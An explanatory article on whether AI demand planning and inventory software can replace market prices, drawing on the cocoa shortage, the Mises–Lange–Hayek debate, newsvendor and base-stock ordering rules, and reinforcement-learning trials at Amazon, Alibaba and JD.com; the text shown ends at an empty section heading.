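# Can AI demand planning and logistics optimisation replace price signals in allocating goods?

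## What do prices do in allocating goods?

Demand planning means estimating how much of each product customers will want and ordering stock to match. Logistics optimisation means choosing where to keep that stock and how to move it. Very large retailers now do both mostly with software, and goods usually move between a retailer's own warehouses without anyone buying or selling them. Some writers conclude that planners could run a whole economy this way. Others answer that the software works only because market prices exist outside the company.

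A price signal is the information a market price carries about how scarce a good is, together with the reason the price gives buyers and sellers to act on that information. AI planning software would have to replace both. Economists have argued since 1920 over whether planners can do without price signals. The recent history of cocoa gives a fairly full picture of how price signals work, including where they work badly.

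### The cocoa shortage

More than half of the world's cocoa comes from Ghana and Ivory Coast, and between 2021 and 2024 the world's harvests fell short of demand. A Rabobank analyst quoted in eNCA's *Chocolate prices high before Christmas despite cocoa fall* blamed ageing trees and two plant diseases in those countries, and said that farmers on low incomes had used little fertiliser or pesticide. Fortune (2024) reported that by December 2024 the price had almost tripled within the year. Much of the rise came in a short period, when the New York price rose 64%, from $7,061 a tonne to $11,545, according to the International Cocoa Organization's *Cocoa Market Report December 2024* (2024).

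Chocolate makers shrank their bars, raised their prices and used less cocoa, according to Telegraph.ng's *Chocolate prices remain high despite cocoa fall ahead of Christmas*. Lambertz, a German maker of chocolate-glazed gingerbread, bought cocoa ahead. In December 2025, when cocoa prices were already falling, it still held enough high-priced cocoa to last until almost mid-2026, its owner said in The Star's *Cocoa prices fall. Why isn’t chocolate cheaper?* (2025). Other firms looked for substitutes. Rabobank thought cocoa-free ingredients were moving from small experiments into company strategy, though for coatings and fillings and not yet for ordinary bars, according to The Nightly's *Confectionery manufacturers look to cocoa-free chocolate as global prices soar*. The effects reached shoppers with some delay. Chocolate prices in Spain rose 2.9% between 2017 and 2021, then almost 63% between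 January 2022 and November 2025, according to the Catalan newspaper Ara.

The governments of Ghana and Ivory Coast set the price that cocoa farmers receive, so a rise in New York reaches the farm only when officials pass it on. They did raise the guaranteed price, and growers spent the money on fertiliser, machinery and new trees. BakeryAndSnacks' *Cocoa whiplash* (2026) reports that world output in the 2024/25 season recovered by 7.4% to 4.69 million tonnes, while grindings (the quantity of beans that factories process) fell. Price was only part of the reason for the good harvest, which one Ivorian farmer who spoke to Telegraph.ng attributed to rain. Rival suppliers also shipped more. Weston's *Cocoa Rallies as Next-Season Production Downgrades Dominate Trade* (2026) reports that Nigeria's exports in June 2026 were 30% higher than a year earlier.

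By July 2026 the cocoa price had dropped nearly 75% from its peak. In DW's *How the cocoa price crash is crushing West African farmers* (2026), a grower in Ivory Coast describes having to choose between sending the children to school and bringing in the whole harvest.

### Four jobs of a price

The cocoa price did four jobs in these years, and anyone who wanted to do without it would need some other means for each.

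The exchange price of cocoa signalled its scarcity. A gingerbread maker could see from the price that cocoa had become much harder to get than flour or sugar, without knowing anything about tree diseases in Ghana.

The price also rewarded people for responding. The economists Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok call a price "a signal wrapped up in an incentive", a phrase the website Human Progress used in 2025 to argue against proposals for AI planning. People can have the signal without the incentive. A Ghanaian farmer could look up the New York price on a phone and still have no means or reason to buy fertiliser until the government raised the price paid to farmers.

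Meanwhile, the price divided up the available beans, and nobody had to choose which bakeries and families should go without. Buyers who did not think cocoa was worth the new price, or who could not afford it, bought less, and total purchases fell towards what the harvest allowed. Each buyer's share depended on ability to pay as much as on want. This is the usual reason for rationing, which means dividing a scarce good by rule, queue, lottery or quota instead of by price.

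The remaining job of prices is to let people compare options that use different resources. A coating without cocoa takes different crops, machines and hours of labour from a coating with it. A manufacturer can't add tonnes of beans to hours of machine time, but it can add up each recipe's costs in euros and see which total is lower. The dispute over planning began with this job, which people seldom notice in daily life.

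### Mises, Lange and Hayek

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) asked what would become of such comparisons if the state owned all the means of production. He granted that consumer goods would still have something like prices. If the state handed out coupons for tobacco, people would swap what they received, and a rate of perhaps five cigarettes to one cigar would emerge. An office that still counted a cigar as three cigarettes would give too little to everyone who got cigarettes. But he argued that no exchange rates could form between producer goods, which are used to make other goods, because the state would own every steel mill and machine tool and nobody could buy or sell them.

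Two of Mises's examples show why he thought this was fatal. A community can decide without any arithmetic whether it would rather have 1,000 hectolitres of wine or 500 of oil, but it can't so easily decide whether to use a watercourse for electricity or extend a coal mine. Each option takes years and uses labour, metal and land in different proportions, and all of those inputs have other uses. Mises's strongest claim is that without money prices for producer goods, planners could never discover which option was cheaper, however clearly they knew which final goods they wanted. In-kind planning, which works in physical quantities such as tonnes and hours, would give them a list of inputs for each option but no common unit for adding them up.

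Ludwig von Mises accepted that money cannot measure everything. The builder of a waterworks, for example, cannot enter the lost beauty of a waterfall in the accounts and has to weigh it separately. Mises also admitted that the state and municipal enterprises of his day could calculate well, because they operated in a society that still traded with money. They could use market prices and copy the improvements of private firms. Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski see Walmart as evidence that planning works at great scale. The dispute over that claim is largely about whether Walmart, like those earlier enterprises, relies on prices from the market around it.

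Mises's argument depends on the premise that only trade between owners can produce a usable price. Lange (1936), a Polish socialist economist, rejected this premise in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*. Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone had already described the equilibrium of a socialist economy, in which supply matches demand for every good, as a system of simultaneous equations. Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins objected that nobody could in practice solve thousands of equations at once. Lange replied that a socialist economy would not require anyone to do so.

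In Lange's scheme, consumers still spend money in shops, and a Central Planning Board announces a price for every producer good. Factory managers must treat these prices as given, produce at the lowest cost they can, and expand output until the cost of one more unit equals its price. Their decisions determine the demand for each good and its supply. The Board raises the price if demand exceeds supply and lowers it if supply exceeds demand, and then everyone decides again. The Board could start from random prices, but Lange expected that in practice it would start from existing ones and adjust them in small steps.

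To see how the rule works, suppose that at a price of *p* managers ask for 220 − *p* tonnes of steel and the mills offer *p* − 10. At a price of 100, managers ask for 120 tonnes and the mills offer 90, leaving a shortage of 30. The Board raises the price by a third of the shortage, to 110, and the shortage shrinks to 10. Further rounds bring the price closer to 115, where managers ask for 105 tonnes and the mills offer the same amount. The Board only has to compare the two totals, without learning how anyone makes or uses steel. However, the price may never settle if the steps are too large. If the Board raised the price by the full shortage, to 130, there would be a surplus of 30, and cutting the price by the full surplus would return it to 100 and restart the cycle.

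Lange's strongest claim is that a price can guide production without a market, provided that someone adjusts it in the right direction and everyone else takes it as given. In an essay published in 1967, he conceded that he had only assumed this process would settle down. By then he thought the procedure was out of date, because a computer could solve the equations in less than a second, "so what's the trouble?" He added that real markets are slow and that they oscillate, as when producers respond to today's price with output that arrives much later. Cocoa since 2021 looks rather like an example of this. But he still saw a role for the market, because some economic processes were too complex for any computer. Socialist countries also sold consumer goods for money, so planners had to wait for actual sales to confirm their forecasts.

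The scheme is weaker at the second of the four jobs, reward. Lange's managers are told to minimise costs, but the price rule itself gives them no reason to obey. Hayek replied in 1940 by asking what would motivate the heads of enterprises and what would stop them from cheating, as Jacek Kochanowicz recounts in an introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay. In his view, checking their figures would take a great many controllers, who would also have to work out what each manager could have done instead.

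Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no single mind ever has all the facts needed to allocate resources, a problem that faster calculation does not solve. If one mind did have them, he agreed, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic, but it would still need a numerical index of value for each scarce resource. He and Lange therefore agreed on the need for price-like numbers. In practice, one person knows of an idle machine, another of a ship about to sail half empty, and a third of surplus stock that would cover an interruption in supplies. Such knowledge goes stale quickly, and much of it is lost when statisticians combine items that differ in place or quality into a total. Hayek concluded that decisions which depend on it must rest with the "man on the spot".

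That person still needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek's example of tin shows how little. Suppose that a source of tin fails, or that someone finds a profitable new use for it. Users of tin don't need to know which happened. They see that tin costs more and use less of it. Some of them turn to substitutes, which then become scarcer too, and the adjustment spreads to people who have never thought about tin. His strongest claim is that the price system leads tens of thousands of people to move in the right direction, though no one gives an order and hardly anyone knows the cause.

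The charge that a central board could not collect managers' local knowledge partly fails against Lange's rule, because the Board in the steel example never asked for that knowledge. But the Board does have to decide what counts as one good before it can announce a price. Steel at the dockside today and steel at an inland depot next month are different things to a shipyard with a gap in its schedule, and a list that gives them a single price hides the difference. A longer list, revised more often, would help, and computing might help the Board produce one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI can turn much of the knowledge that Hayek thought inseparable from the person on the spot into data that a central office can use.

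Market prices also leave out information. Hayek thought price adjustments were "probably never" perfect, and worked less well the more rigid prices became. In October 2026, cocoa for December delivery traded at about $5,645 a tonne. *Cocoa's Near-Term Surplus Masks a Shrinking West African Crop* (Weston, 2026) reports that exchange warehouses held their largest stocks in more than two years, while the next West African crop looked considerably smaller. The December price combined the effects of current plenty and expected scarcity. Contracts for more distant months separate the two to some extent, but a firm deciding whether to rebuild its recipes around a substitute would want to know about stocks and harvests as well as the price.

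### Four meanings of "substitute for prices"

Lange proposed removing the market for producer goods but keeping prices for them. Other proposals remove the prices too, while a retailer's software does without prices only within the company. The claim that planning can replace market prices can therefore mean at least four things.

| Level | What planning takes over | Market prices that remain |
|---|---|---|
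| Inside one firm | The movement of goods among a company's own warehouses, shops and departments | Those of everything the company buys, hires and sells |
| Across one supply network | Orders, stock and transport shared by a retailer, its suppliers and its carriers | Those the network pays to outsiders, those shoppers pay, and those of rival networks |
| For producer goods | The assignment of steel, machinery, cocoa beans and the like to their users | Those that consumers pay for finished goods |
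| For everything | The sharing out of finished goods among households as well | None, apart from any private swaps |

The answer may differ by level, because the planner has fewer existing prices to use at each successive level. A firm that plans its own deliveries can compare the cost of its trucks with what a haulier would charge. A supply network can also use outside prices, but it has several owners, and someone must decide which of them pays for stocking errors in the shared plan. Mises and Lange were both arguing about producer goods, for which a central planner has no outside prices to copy, except perhaps from foreign trade, and must either calculate prices or manage without them. Consumers' spending still shows which finished goods they want more of.

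Success at one level is therefore weak evidence about the next. Comparisons at the two higher levels are also difficult because people often judge one system by a theorem about its ideal form and the other by its historical failures. Fernández Salguero (2026) criticises this habit in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*. If planning covers everything, officials must also decide who gets what, and they lose the evidence that spending provides. Some of that evidence might return through trade that officials didn't arrange. Mises expected people with tobacco coupons to start trading almost at once, and the number of cigarettes they exchanged for a cigar would be a price.

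## How does a large retailer's software decide what to order?

Suppose a large online retailer sells kettles. One program forecasts how many customers will want, and another decides how many to buy from the manufacturer and which warehouses should hold them. When a customer places an order, a third program picks the warehouse that ships it. The software uses prices mostly when deciding how many kettles to buy, because it weighs the profit on a sale against the loss on an unsold kettle.

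### Forecasting demand

A demand forecast starts from the product's sales history. According to Amazon Science's *The history of Amazon's forecasting algorithm*, Amazon in 2008 used textbook statistical methods that extend past patterns into the future. These methods worked well for products with steady sales but poorly for new products and seasonal goods such as winter jackets. Engineers added separate components for seasons, price cuts and uncertainty, until the system became very hard to maintain. Kari Torkkola, a researcher at the company, then noticed that products in different categories often behave alike, so the forecast for a new laptop can draw on how similar products sold after their launch. Amazon eventually replaced most of the components with a single neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples. Amazon Science reports a 15-fold improvement in accuracy but doesn't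 explain how accuracy was measured.

Amazon's older system predicted a single number for each product, which isn't enough to decide an order. Suppose the forecast is 100 for both the kettle and a novelty toy. Kettle sales nearly always fall between 90 and 110, while the toy might sell 20 or 300. How much extra stock to buy depends on this spread, and on whether running out costs more than having some left over. The network therefore estimates a probability distribution, expressed as quantiles. The 90% quantile is the number that demand has a 90% chance of not exceeding. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, advises shops to stock up to a high quantile for products they almost never want to run out of, and to a lower one for things like pencils, which customers can easily replace.

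Engineers train a network to predict the 90% quantile by penalising its errors unevenly. Each unit of demand above the prediction adds 0.9 points to the penalty, and each unit below it adds 0.1. Predicting average demand would score badly, because demand would exceed the prediction about half the time. The average penalty is lowest when demand exceeds the prediction one time in ten.

### The newsvendor rule

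In the simplest ordering problem, called the newsvendor problem, a newspaper seller must buy copies in the morning without knowing how many people will want one. Retailers face the same problem with any product they can order only once, such as a Christmas edition kettle.

Let *p* be the selling price, *c* the cost of buying one unit and *s* the salvage value, which is what an unsold unit fetches in a clearance. Suppose the retailer has decided to buy *Q* units and considers one more. If demand exceeds *Q*, the extra unit sells and earns *p* − *c*. Otherwise it goes to clearance and loses *c* − *s*. Write *F*(*Q*) for the probability that demand is *Q* or less. The extra unit is worth buying as long as

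(1 − *F*(*Q*)) × (*p* − *c*) > *F*(*Q*) × (*c* − *s*).

As *Q* grows, the expected gain on the left shrinks and the expected loss on the right grows. The best order is the one at which they are equal:

*F*(*Q*) = (*p* − *c*) / (*p* − *s*).

The retailer should therefore buy enough that the chance of covering all demand equals this ratio. The chance of a stockout, when customers want a product but none is left, is then one minus this ratio.

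Suppose a kettle sells for 10, costs 6 and has a salvage value of 4. Each sale earns 4 and each leftover loses 2, so the ratio is 4/(4 + 2), or 0.667. If demand follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, it stays below about 113 two-thirds of the time. The retailer should order 113 kettles and accept a one-in-three chance of running out.

If the manufacturer raises its price to 8, each sale earns only 2 and each leftover loses 4. The ratio falls to 0.333, and the best order drops to about 87, even though the forecast hasn't changed. The manufacturer may be paying more for steel or recovering from a strike, but the retailer doesn't need to know which, just as Hayek's users of tin didn't need to know why tin had become scarce.

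In this example, overlooking a price increase reduces expected profit more than ignoring the uncertainty in demand. At a cost of 6, a retailer that ignored the uncertainty and ordered the average of 100 would expect a profit of about 328, against 335 for the best order. If the cost rose to 8 and the retailer still ordered 113, it would expect about 109, against 135 if it cut its order to 87.

### Repeated orders and lead times

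An ordinary kettle left over this week can be sold next week, so a surplus costs the retailer only storage. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025) sets the cost of each missed sale at the lost profit plus any loss of goodwill, and the cost of each leftover at one period's storage. If storage costs 0.50 a week and goodwill is ignored, the ratio becomes 4/4.5, or 0.889, and the best stock level rises from 113 to about 137. A retailer that starts the week with 60 kettles should order 77.

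This is a base-stock policy, a rule that orders enough to bring stock on hand and on order up to a target level. The target has to be higher when there is a lead time, the time between placing an order and receiving the goods. If the retailer orders every week and deliveries take three weeks, next week's order will arrive four weeks from now, so the target must cover four weeks of demand. Average demand over four weeks is 400 kettles. If demand in each week is independent of demand in the others, the standard deviation over four weeks is 60 and the target is about 473. With 150 kettles in the warehouse and 250 on the way, the retailer orders 73.

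Amazon Science's *Improving forecasting by learning quantile functions* points out that demand in successive weeks is usually correlated. Four separate weekly forecasts leave out this correlation. In the extreme case where one strong week always meant four equally strong weeks, the standard deviation would be 120 and the target about 546.

Base-stock policies also have an important weakness in retail, where most customers won't wait for goods that are out of stock. Kenneth Arrow and co-authors showed in 1958 that such a policy is optimal at a single location if customers do wait, as *Neural Inventory Control in Networks via Hindsight Differentiable Policy Optimization* (Alvo, Russo and Kanoria, 2023) recounts. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) cites surveys in which only 15% to 23% of customers were willing to delay a purchase.

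When customers buy elsewhere instead of waiting for an out-of-stock item, the retailer needs to know when its stock will arrive as well as how much there is. For example, it might have 300 kettles in the warehouse and 100 arriving in three weeks, or 100 in the warehouse and 300 arriving in three weeks. A base-stock policy counts 400 in both cases and places the same order. But in the second case the warehouse will probably run out, customers will leave, and more kettles will remain afterwards than if those customers had waited. If lead times are long, ordering the same quantity every week can work better than a base-stock policy. Nobody has found a simple formula for the best policy in these conditions, which is one reason retailers turned to machine learning.

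### Learning to order from past demand

Reinforcement learning means training a program by letting it make decisions, often in a simulator, and rewarding good results. Madeka and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, built their simulator from the company's records and used 104 weeks of data on 80,000 products for training.

The simulator replays each product's history week by week. In each week the neural network receives the current stock, the orders in transit, past demand and page views, the distance to public holidays, the product's brand and description, and its price and cost. It answers with an order quantity. The simulator adds the deliveries due that week and subtracts the demand that really occurred, with an estimate from page views for weeks when the product was out of stock. It then calculates the reward:

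reward = price × min(demand, stock) − cost × quantity ordered.

The reward is the week's cash flow. If the warehouse holds 110 kettles priced at 10 each, customers want 120, and the network orders 90 more at 6 each, the reward is 10 × 110 − 6 × 90 = 560. The program maximises the objective function, which is the sum of these rewards over all products and weeks, with later weeks discounted. The researchers must also decide what leftover stock is worth when the simulation ends. If they value it at nothing, the network learns to buy cautiously.

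In most reinforcement learning, the program varies its decisions at random and repeats the ones that score well. Amazon's method, DirectBackprop, avoids most of this trial and error because the simulator is a chain of simple arithmetic. Software can work backwards through the chain and calculate how the total reward would change if any number inside the network were slightly larger. These rates of change are called gradients, and training repeatedly adjusts the network in the direction they indicate.

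In the example of the one-off Christmas kettle, the gradients adjust the software towards larger orders where stock fell short of demand, because one more kettle would have earned 4. Where kettles were left over, one more would have lost 2, so the gradients adjust it towards smaller orders. Over many products, these adjustments cancel out when stock covers demand in two-thirds of cases, which is the newsvendor ratio, even though no one programmed that ratio in.

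Maggiar and colleagues tested whether networks find such rules, using simulated products for which theorists already knew the best policy. They gave the network each product's previous 32 periods of demand but no information about base-stock policies. For each extra unit in stock, the trained network ordered almost exactly one unit less, as a base-stock policy would. Its reward was within 0.5% of that of the best possible policy, which was calculated from the true distribution of demand. Even a network trained on three products learned the shape of the rule, though it set poor target stock levels.

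The network's advantage over the standard rule appeared in harder problems. When customers would not wait for out-of-stock goods, the network earned 0.8% more than a base-stock policy if deliveries took two periods and 5.7% more if they took seven, even though the base-stock policy used the true demand distribution. For goods that expire after two periods, the network earned 23% more than a base-stock policy that ignored expiry, but slightly less than one whose target the researchers had tuned separately for each product. Part of the 23% gain therefore came from comparing the network with a weak policy.

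Madeka and colleagues compared policies on 19 weeks of Amazon data from after the network's training period. DirectBackprop earned 79% of what a buyer with perfect foresight would have earned, and a newsvendor policy earned 65%. The simulated conditions were easier than real ones in some respects, because suppliers always delivered the full quantity ordered and orders had no size limit. The researchers warned that a policy that always buys too much could turn out better if real suppliers often deliver less than the retailer ordered.

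### When orders change the data

Replaying history makes sense only if the retailer's orders have no effect on demand, lead times, prices or costs. For example, customers in a given week of 2018 would need to have wanted the same number of kettles whether the warehouse held 50 or 500. If this condition holds, one set of records can test any policy, including policies never used.

Madeka and colleagues proved a limit on the error of such tests, also assuming that products behave independently. The limit shrinks with the square root of the number of products, so having four times as many products halves it. An event that disrupts thousands of products in the same week would weaken this guarantee.

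For one retailer's kettles in an ordinary year, the assumption of no effect is reasonable. Large retailers often match their competitors' prices, so the researchers could treat even the selling price as an outside input. But the assumption can fail. Suppose customers buy 120 kettles a week when a nearby warehouse can deliver the next day, and 100 when delivery is slow. If the records come from years of slow delivery, demand in the simulator stays at 100 however much stock a new policy places near customers, so the network is trained without the 20 extra sales that faster delivery would bring.

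Costs can respond to orders too. The reward formula uses the same cost per kettle for an order of ten or ten million, while a real manufacturer might offer a discount, or run out of capacity and deliver late. A gingerbread maker could test a different buying plan against the cocoa prices of 2024, because its purchases are too small to move the New York price. A company that bought a third of the world's harvest could not, because buying differently would have changed prices and perhaps harvests. A planning office for a whole economy would have the same problem with almost every good. It would need a model of how producers and consumers react, and records of how they behaved under the old arrangements would be only a starting point.

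A milder form of this problem arises inside a retailer whenever it changes its ordering software. *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues, 2026) studies two past deployments of new ordering policies at a major retailer. The retailer needed to predict how many goods would reach its warehouses, but its records showed only what had happened under earlier policies. The researchers trained a forecasting network on simulations of the new policy and compared it with the same network trained on the real records. Training on the simulated data lowered the average error by 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points in a deployment covering about 20,000 products, and by 12.5 to 18.7 points in one covering about 100,000.

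The simulator was far from exact, however. For individual products in the smaller deployment, simulated sales explained 92% of the variation in real sales, but simulated orders explained only 24% of the variation in real orders. Sales are easier to simulate because the simulator replays the real demand. Orders depend on how the policy responds, so they better indicate how hard it is to predict a system's behaviour under a new policy.

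### Adding known rules

A network trained on past data can behave strangely in situations absent from that data. Maggiar and colleagues trained networks on part of the 2013 sales data from Corporación Favorita, an Ecuadorian grocer, and tested them on later years, which included the earthquake of April 2016. Demand jumped after the earthquake and the networks placed large orders. Some then held far more stock than they ever had in training. At those stock levels their output was little better than noise, and they kept buying more and more.

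A human buyer would know to order less when the warehouse is full. Theorists have proved a precise version of this for products with lead times and impatient customers: each extra unit in stock or in transit should reduce the order, but by no more than one unit. The Amazon researchers added this knowledge to the training reward:

adjusted reward = reward − *λ* × (sum of squared violations).

A violation is the amount by which the network's response breaks one of the known rules, and *λ* sets how heavily violations count. The network's design stays the same. The researchers considered networks that make some violations impossible by design, but these would have enforced only some of the known rules, and they tend to be less flexible or difficult to train.

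They trained 200 networks with the penalty and 200 without it, each on 1,000 products. The penalty helped mainly by preventing rare catastrophic failures. The average reward in the test was about 2,200 with the penalty and about −735,000 without it, because some networks trained without it failed catastrophically. The median networks' rewards differed by less than 0.1%, and the two averages were also close when the networks were trained on 10,000 products.

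Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, adds similar knowledge in a different way. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *DeepStock*, describe a network that chooses a target level of stock and leaves the order to a fixed formula:

order = max(target − stock on hand and on order, 0).

The formula subtracts current stock from the network's target, so a full warehouse automatically reduces the order. The network sets that target by weighting recent demand, longer-term demand, and short- and long-range forecasts. This lets one network handle both a product that sells ten units a week and one that sells ten thousand. The network also receives the stock level as an input, so it could in principle learn to cancel the subtraction. The formula therefore guides training without ruling out other policies.

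The main benefit of using the base-stock formula is faster tuning. Engineers must tune the many settings of standard reinforcement learning by trial and error, and each trial takes about 24 hours at Alibaba. In an experiment with artificial data, PPO, a common version, needed 32 trials to outperform Amazon's gradient method when neither used the formula, but only 7 when both did. Alibaba now uses one network for all the products whose stock it manages on Tmall, its online marketplace.

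Researchers disagree about which training method is better. Alvo and colleagues found that gradient training came within 0.35% of the best possible result in four kinds of problem where they could calculate or bound that result. Xie and colleagues got better results on Alibaba's records from a standard method combined with their formulas. In their artificial tests, the gradient method tended to memorise its examples when it had few of them, but did so less as the number grew.

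Alibaba's objective function also differs from Amazon's. The company found it hard to put a money value on unmet demand, so it trains the network on a weighted combination of how often products run out and how long stock sits in the warehouse. In one set of tests, a 1% reduction in the stockout rate counted for roughly as much as a two-day reduction in storage time. Alibaba's staff have to choose this trade-off because no market sets it. It determines how much stock to risk for the sake of a sale, as the kettle's price and cost did in the newsvendor rule.

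### Warehouses and delivery

When a retailer has several warehouses, the software must choose how much to order for each. If most of the kettles are in New York, the retailer may have to ship one across the country to a customer in Los Angeles. *Outbound Modeling for Inventory Management* (2025) describes how to account for this when training the software. The programs that assign real customer orders to warehouses are too slow and use too much computing power to run billions of times in a simulator, so the paper proposes a faster model that predicts how each arrangement of stock would run down and what the shipping would cost.

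Retailers may also restrict which warehouses can serve which customers. *ORPR* (2025) uses a simulator built on the supply-chain platform of the Chinese retailer JD.com. In that simulator, a sale is lost once both the local warehouse and its regional backup are empty, even if other regions have plenty of stock.

A chain of shops can reduce such mismatches by keeping most of its stock in a central warehouse, where storage is cheaper and total demand is easier to predict, and sending goods to the shops as they need them. If weekly demand at each of 25 shops varies independently with a standard deviation of 30, the standard deviation of total demand is 150, while 25 separate reserves would have to allow for 25 times 30, or 750.

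Alvo and colleagues designed a network for this arrangement. Every shop uses a copy of the same small network, which combines the shop's own situation with a short list of numbers summarising the whole system. Trained on 4 sample histories, this design did better than an ordinary network trained on 256. They also proved, for one specific setting, that a summary of fixed length is enough for optimal results as the number of shops grows. For a shop, the summary serves much the same purpose as the price of tin in Hayek's example. But because the shops have a single owner, the software can send the goods directly, and shop managers don't need a reward for acting on the information.

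## How well do these systems work at Amazon, Alibaba, JD.com and Walmart?

The four retailers have released different kinds of evidence. Amazon's researchers ran randomised trials. JD.com and Alibaba mostly tested new software on products their managers had picked, and Walmart has announced improvements only in general terms. Where results were measured, the new software typically cut the time goods spend in a warehouse by a few days or raised earnings by a few percent. Those gains are relative to the company's earlier software or its own staff.

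### How retailers test new software

A retailer can use the new software for some kettles and the old software for others, then compare the two groups. If chance decides which kettles go into which group, any large difference in results probably comes from the software. If managers decide, the groups may have differed from the start. Researchers then often use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels:

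effect = change under the new software − change under the old software.

A common measure is turnover time, which is average stock divided by average daily sales, or roughly how many days a unit sits in the warehouse. Suppose turnover time falls from 20 days to 15 for the kettles managed with the new software, and from 22 to 20 for the others. The gap between the two groups grows from 2 days to 5, so the difference-in-differences is (15 − 20) − (20 − 22), or −3 days. This equals the software's effect only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without it.

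Products in the same shop also compete with each other. If the new software keeps one kettle in stock and a customer buys it instead of a rival kettle in the other group, the first group gains a sale and the second loses one. The software looks better, but the shop has sold no more kettles.

None of these tests compares planning with prices. The retailer buys both groups of kettles at market prices and sells them to customers who could shop elsewhere. If steel becomes scarce and manufacturers charge more, costs rise in both groups, so the increase has little effect on the difference between them. A retailer could test planning against prices within the company by letting some of its warehouses bid against each other for stock while software assigned stock to the rest. None of the companies in the trials below did this.

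### Amazon

Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues (2024), in *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics*, report three live trials of reinforcement learning. They call the company only "a large e-retailer", but they did the work at Amazon. Each trial lasted several months and covered thousands of products. The comparison group kept the existing base-stock policy.

| Change against the existing system | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 |
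|---|---|---|---|
| Stock held | −15.2% | +11.1% | +3.3% |
| Units ordered | +31.1% | −7.2% | No clear change |
| Sales | No clear change | +3.4% | +1.8% |
| Reward | No clear change | +3.5% | +2.7% |

The reward is the cash-flow measure from the previous section.

The first trial, which Madeka and colleagues had described in 2022, tested a network trained in a simulator where suppliers always deliver in full. The network kept sales steady with 15.2% less stock, even though it ordered 31.1% more units. One possible reason is that real suppliers often send only part of an order. If the share that arrives, called the fill rate, is low, the number of units ordered can rise without a matching rise in the number received.

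Andaz and colleagues then built a more realistic simulator. They trained a second network on purchase orders for 250,000 products to predict how much of each order would arrive and when. If the retailer orders 100 kettles, 45 might come in the first week, 30 two weeks later and the rest never. In a simulation covering February 2019 to February 2020, ordering software trained with these predictions earned 17.8% more than a newsvendor policy, while the older version earned 9.6% more.

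In live Trials 2 and 3, the improved software increased reward by 3.5% and 2.7%, much less than in simulation. Part of the gap may be because the trials compared it with Amazon's working system, which was probably harder to beat than the rule used in the simulation.

The second trial also doesn't show how much of the gain came from better ordering. Stock rose by 11.1%, and a manager might have raised sales with the old software too, by setting it to hold more. For the third trial, the researchers therefore chose a version they expected to hold about as much stock as the existing system. Stock still rose by 3.3%, but the smaller increase makes it more likely that the 2.7% gain came from better ordering.

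### JD.com

JD.com has published more field results than the other three companies, and its reported gains tend to be smaller when the comparison is stricter or the software covers more products.

*A Practical End-to-End Inventory Management Model with Deep Learning* (Qi, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes the first experiment, which ran from 30 March to 30 April 2020. It tested a neural network that calculates orders directly from sales and delivery records, without a separate forecasting step. The network ordered 1,052 products, including tea sets, flour and seasonings, for 12 warehouses. JD.com's marketing and retail teams had volunteered these products, so the researchers matched them with products that had similar demand and lead times but were still ordered using the existing software.

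Products ordered by the network were out of stock on 17% of days, compared with 26% for the matched products. Their storage costs were 26.1% lower, and their combined storage and stockout costs were 40.4% lower. The matched products already cost slightly more to manage in the month before. After a difference-in-differences adjustment for this, the total saving is about 37%.

Nearly three-quarters of the 40.4% saving came from fewer stockouts. The size of the saving depends on the penalty JD.com chose for a missing unit, which was about seven times the charge for a leftover one. With a lower penalty, the same deliveries and sales would have produced a smaller percentage saving.

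JD.com then extended the network to more than 9,000 of the more than 10 million products it offers. *Supercharged by Advanced Analytics* (Hu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) compares the results up to October 2022 with ordering by staff. The stockout rate fell by 1%, and the time goods spent in stock fell from 25.8 to 23.9 days. JD.com's finance department estimated that the system brought in an extra $41 million of net revenue a year and saved $94.7 million in storage costs over the whole period. JD.com included these estimates in its entry for an operations research prize, so it had a reason to present the project favourably.

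Sales managers also made the final decision on each order and could accept the software's recommendation, change it or ignore it. When the pilot began in May 2020, they accepted recommendations without changes for only 14% of the value ordered. Two months later the share was about 71%. Hu and colleagues interpret the increase as a sign that the managers had come to trust the system. But managers were still changing a sizeable share of the orders, so the early results reflect both the software's recommendations and the managers' decisions.

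In September 2025 JD.com tested a newer model, described in *ORPR*, on 331 snack products. Managers again chose the products, this time favouring those for which staff seldom changed the orders. The researchers compared them with similar snacks on the existing software, then made a second comparison that also took account of September 2024, when both groups used that software.

| Result for the new model | Matched snacks only | Also allowing for the year before |
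|---|---|---|
| Turnover time | 5.27 days shorter | 4.07 days shorter |
| In-stock rate | 2.29% higher | 0.47% higher |
| Storage costs | 29.95% lower | Rose 3.7%, against 22.05% for the other group |

About four-fifths of the apparent improvement in availability disappears in the second comparison, and the saving in storage costs is about half as large. Storage costs rose 3.7% from the year before for the chosen snacks and 22.05% for the others. The chosen snacks' costs were therefore about 15% lower than if they had risen as fast as the others'.

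The chosen snacks also did better than the simulations had suggested. On historical data for 5,319 snack products, the model had shortened turnover time by only 1.73 days. Perhaps the managers picked products with more room for improvement than snacks in general. The researchers left lost sales out of the live results, because nobody can observe what customers would have bought if a product had been in stock. In the 2020 experiment, most of the reported saving came from avoided stockouts.

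Expert buyers could still improve the new model's decisions. In a simulation of a major sales promotion, the model cut total costs by 9.9% compared with JD.com's existing system, but it ordered too cautiously because most of its training data came from ordinary weeks. When the researchers trained it further on a small set of expert buyers' decisions, the saving rose to 11.2%.

#### Placing stock near customers

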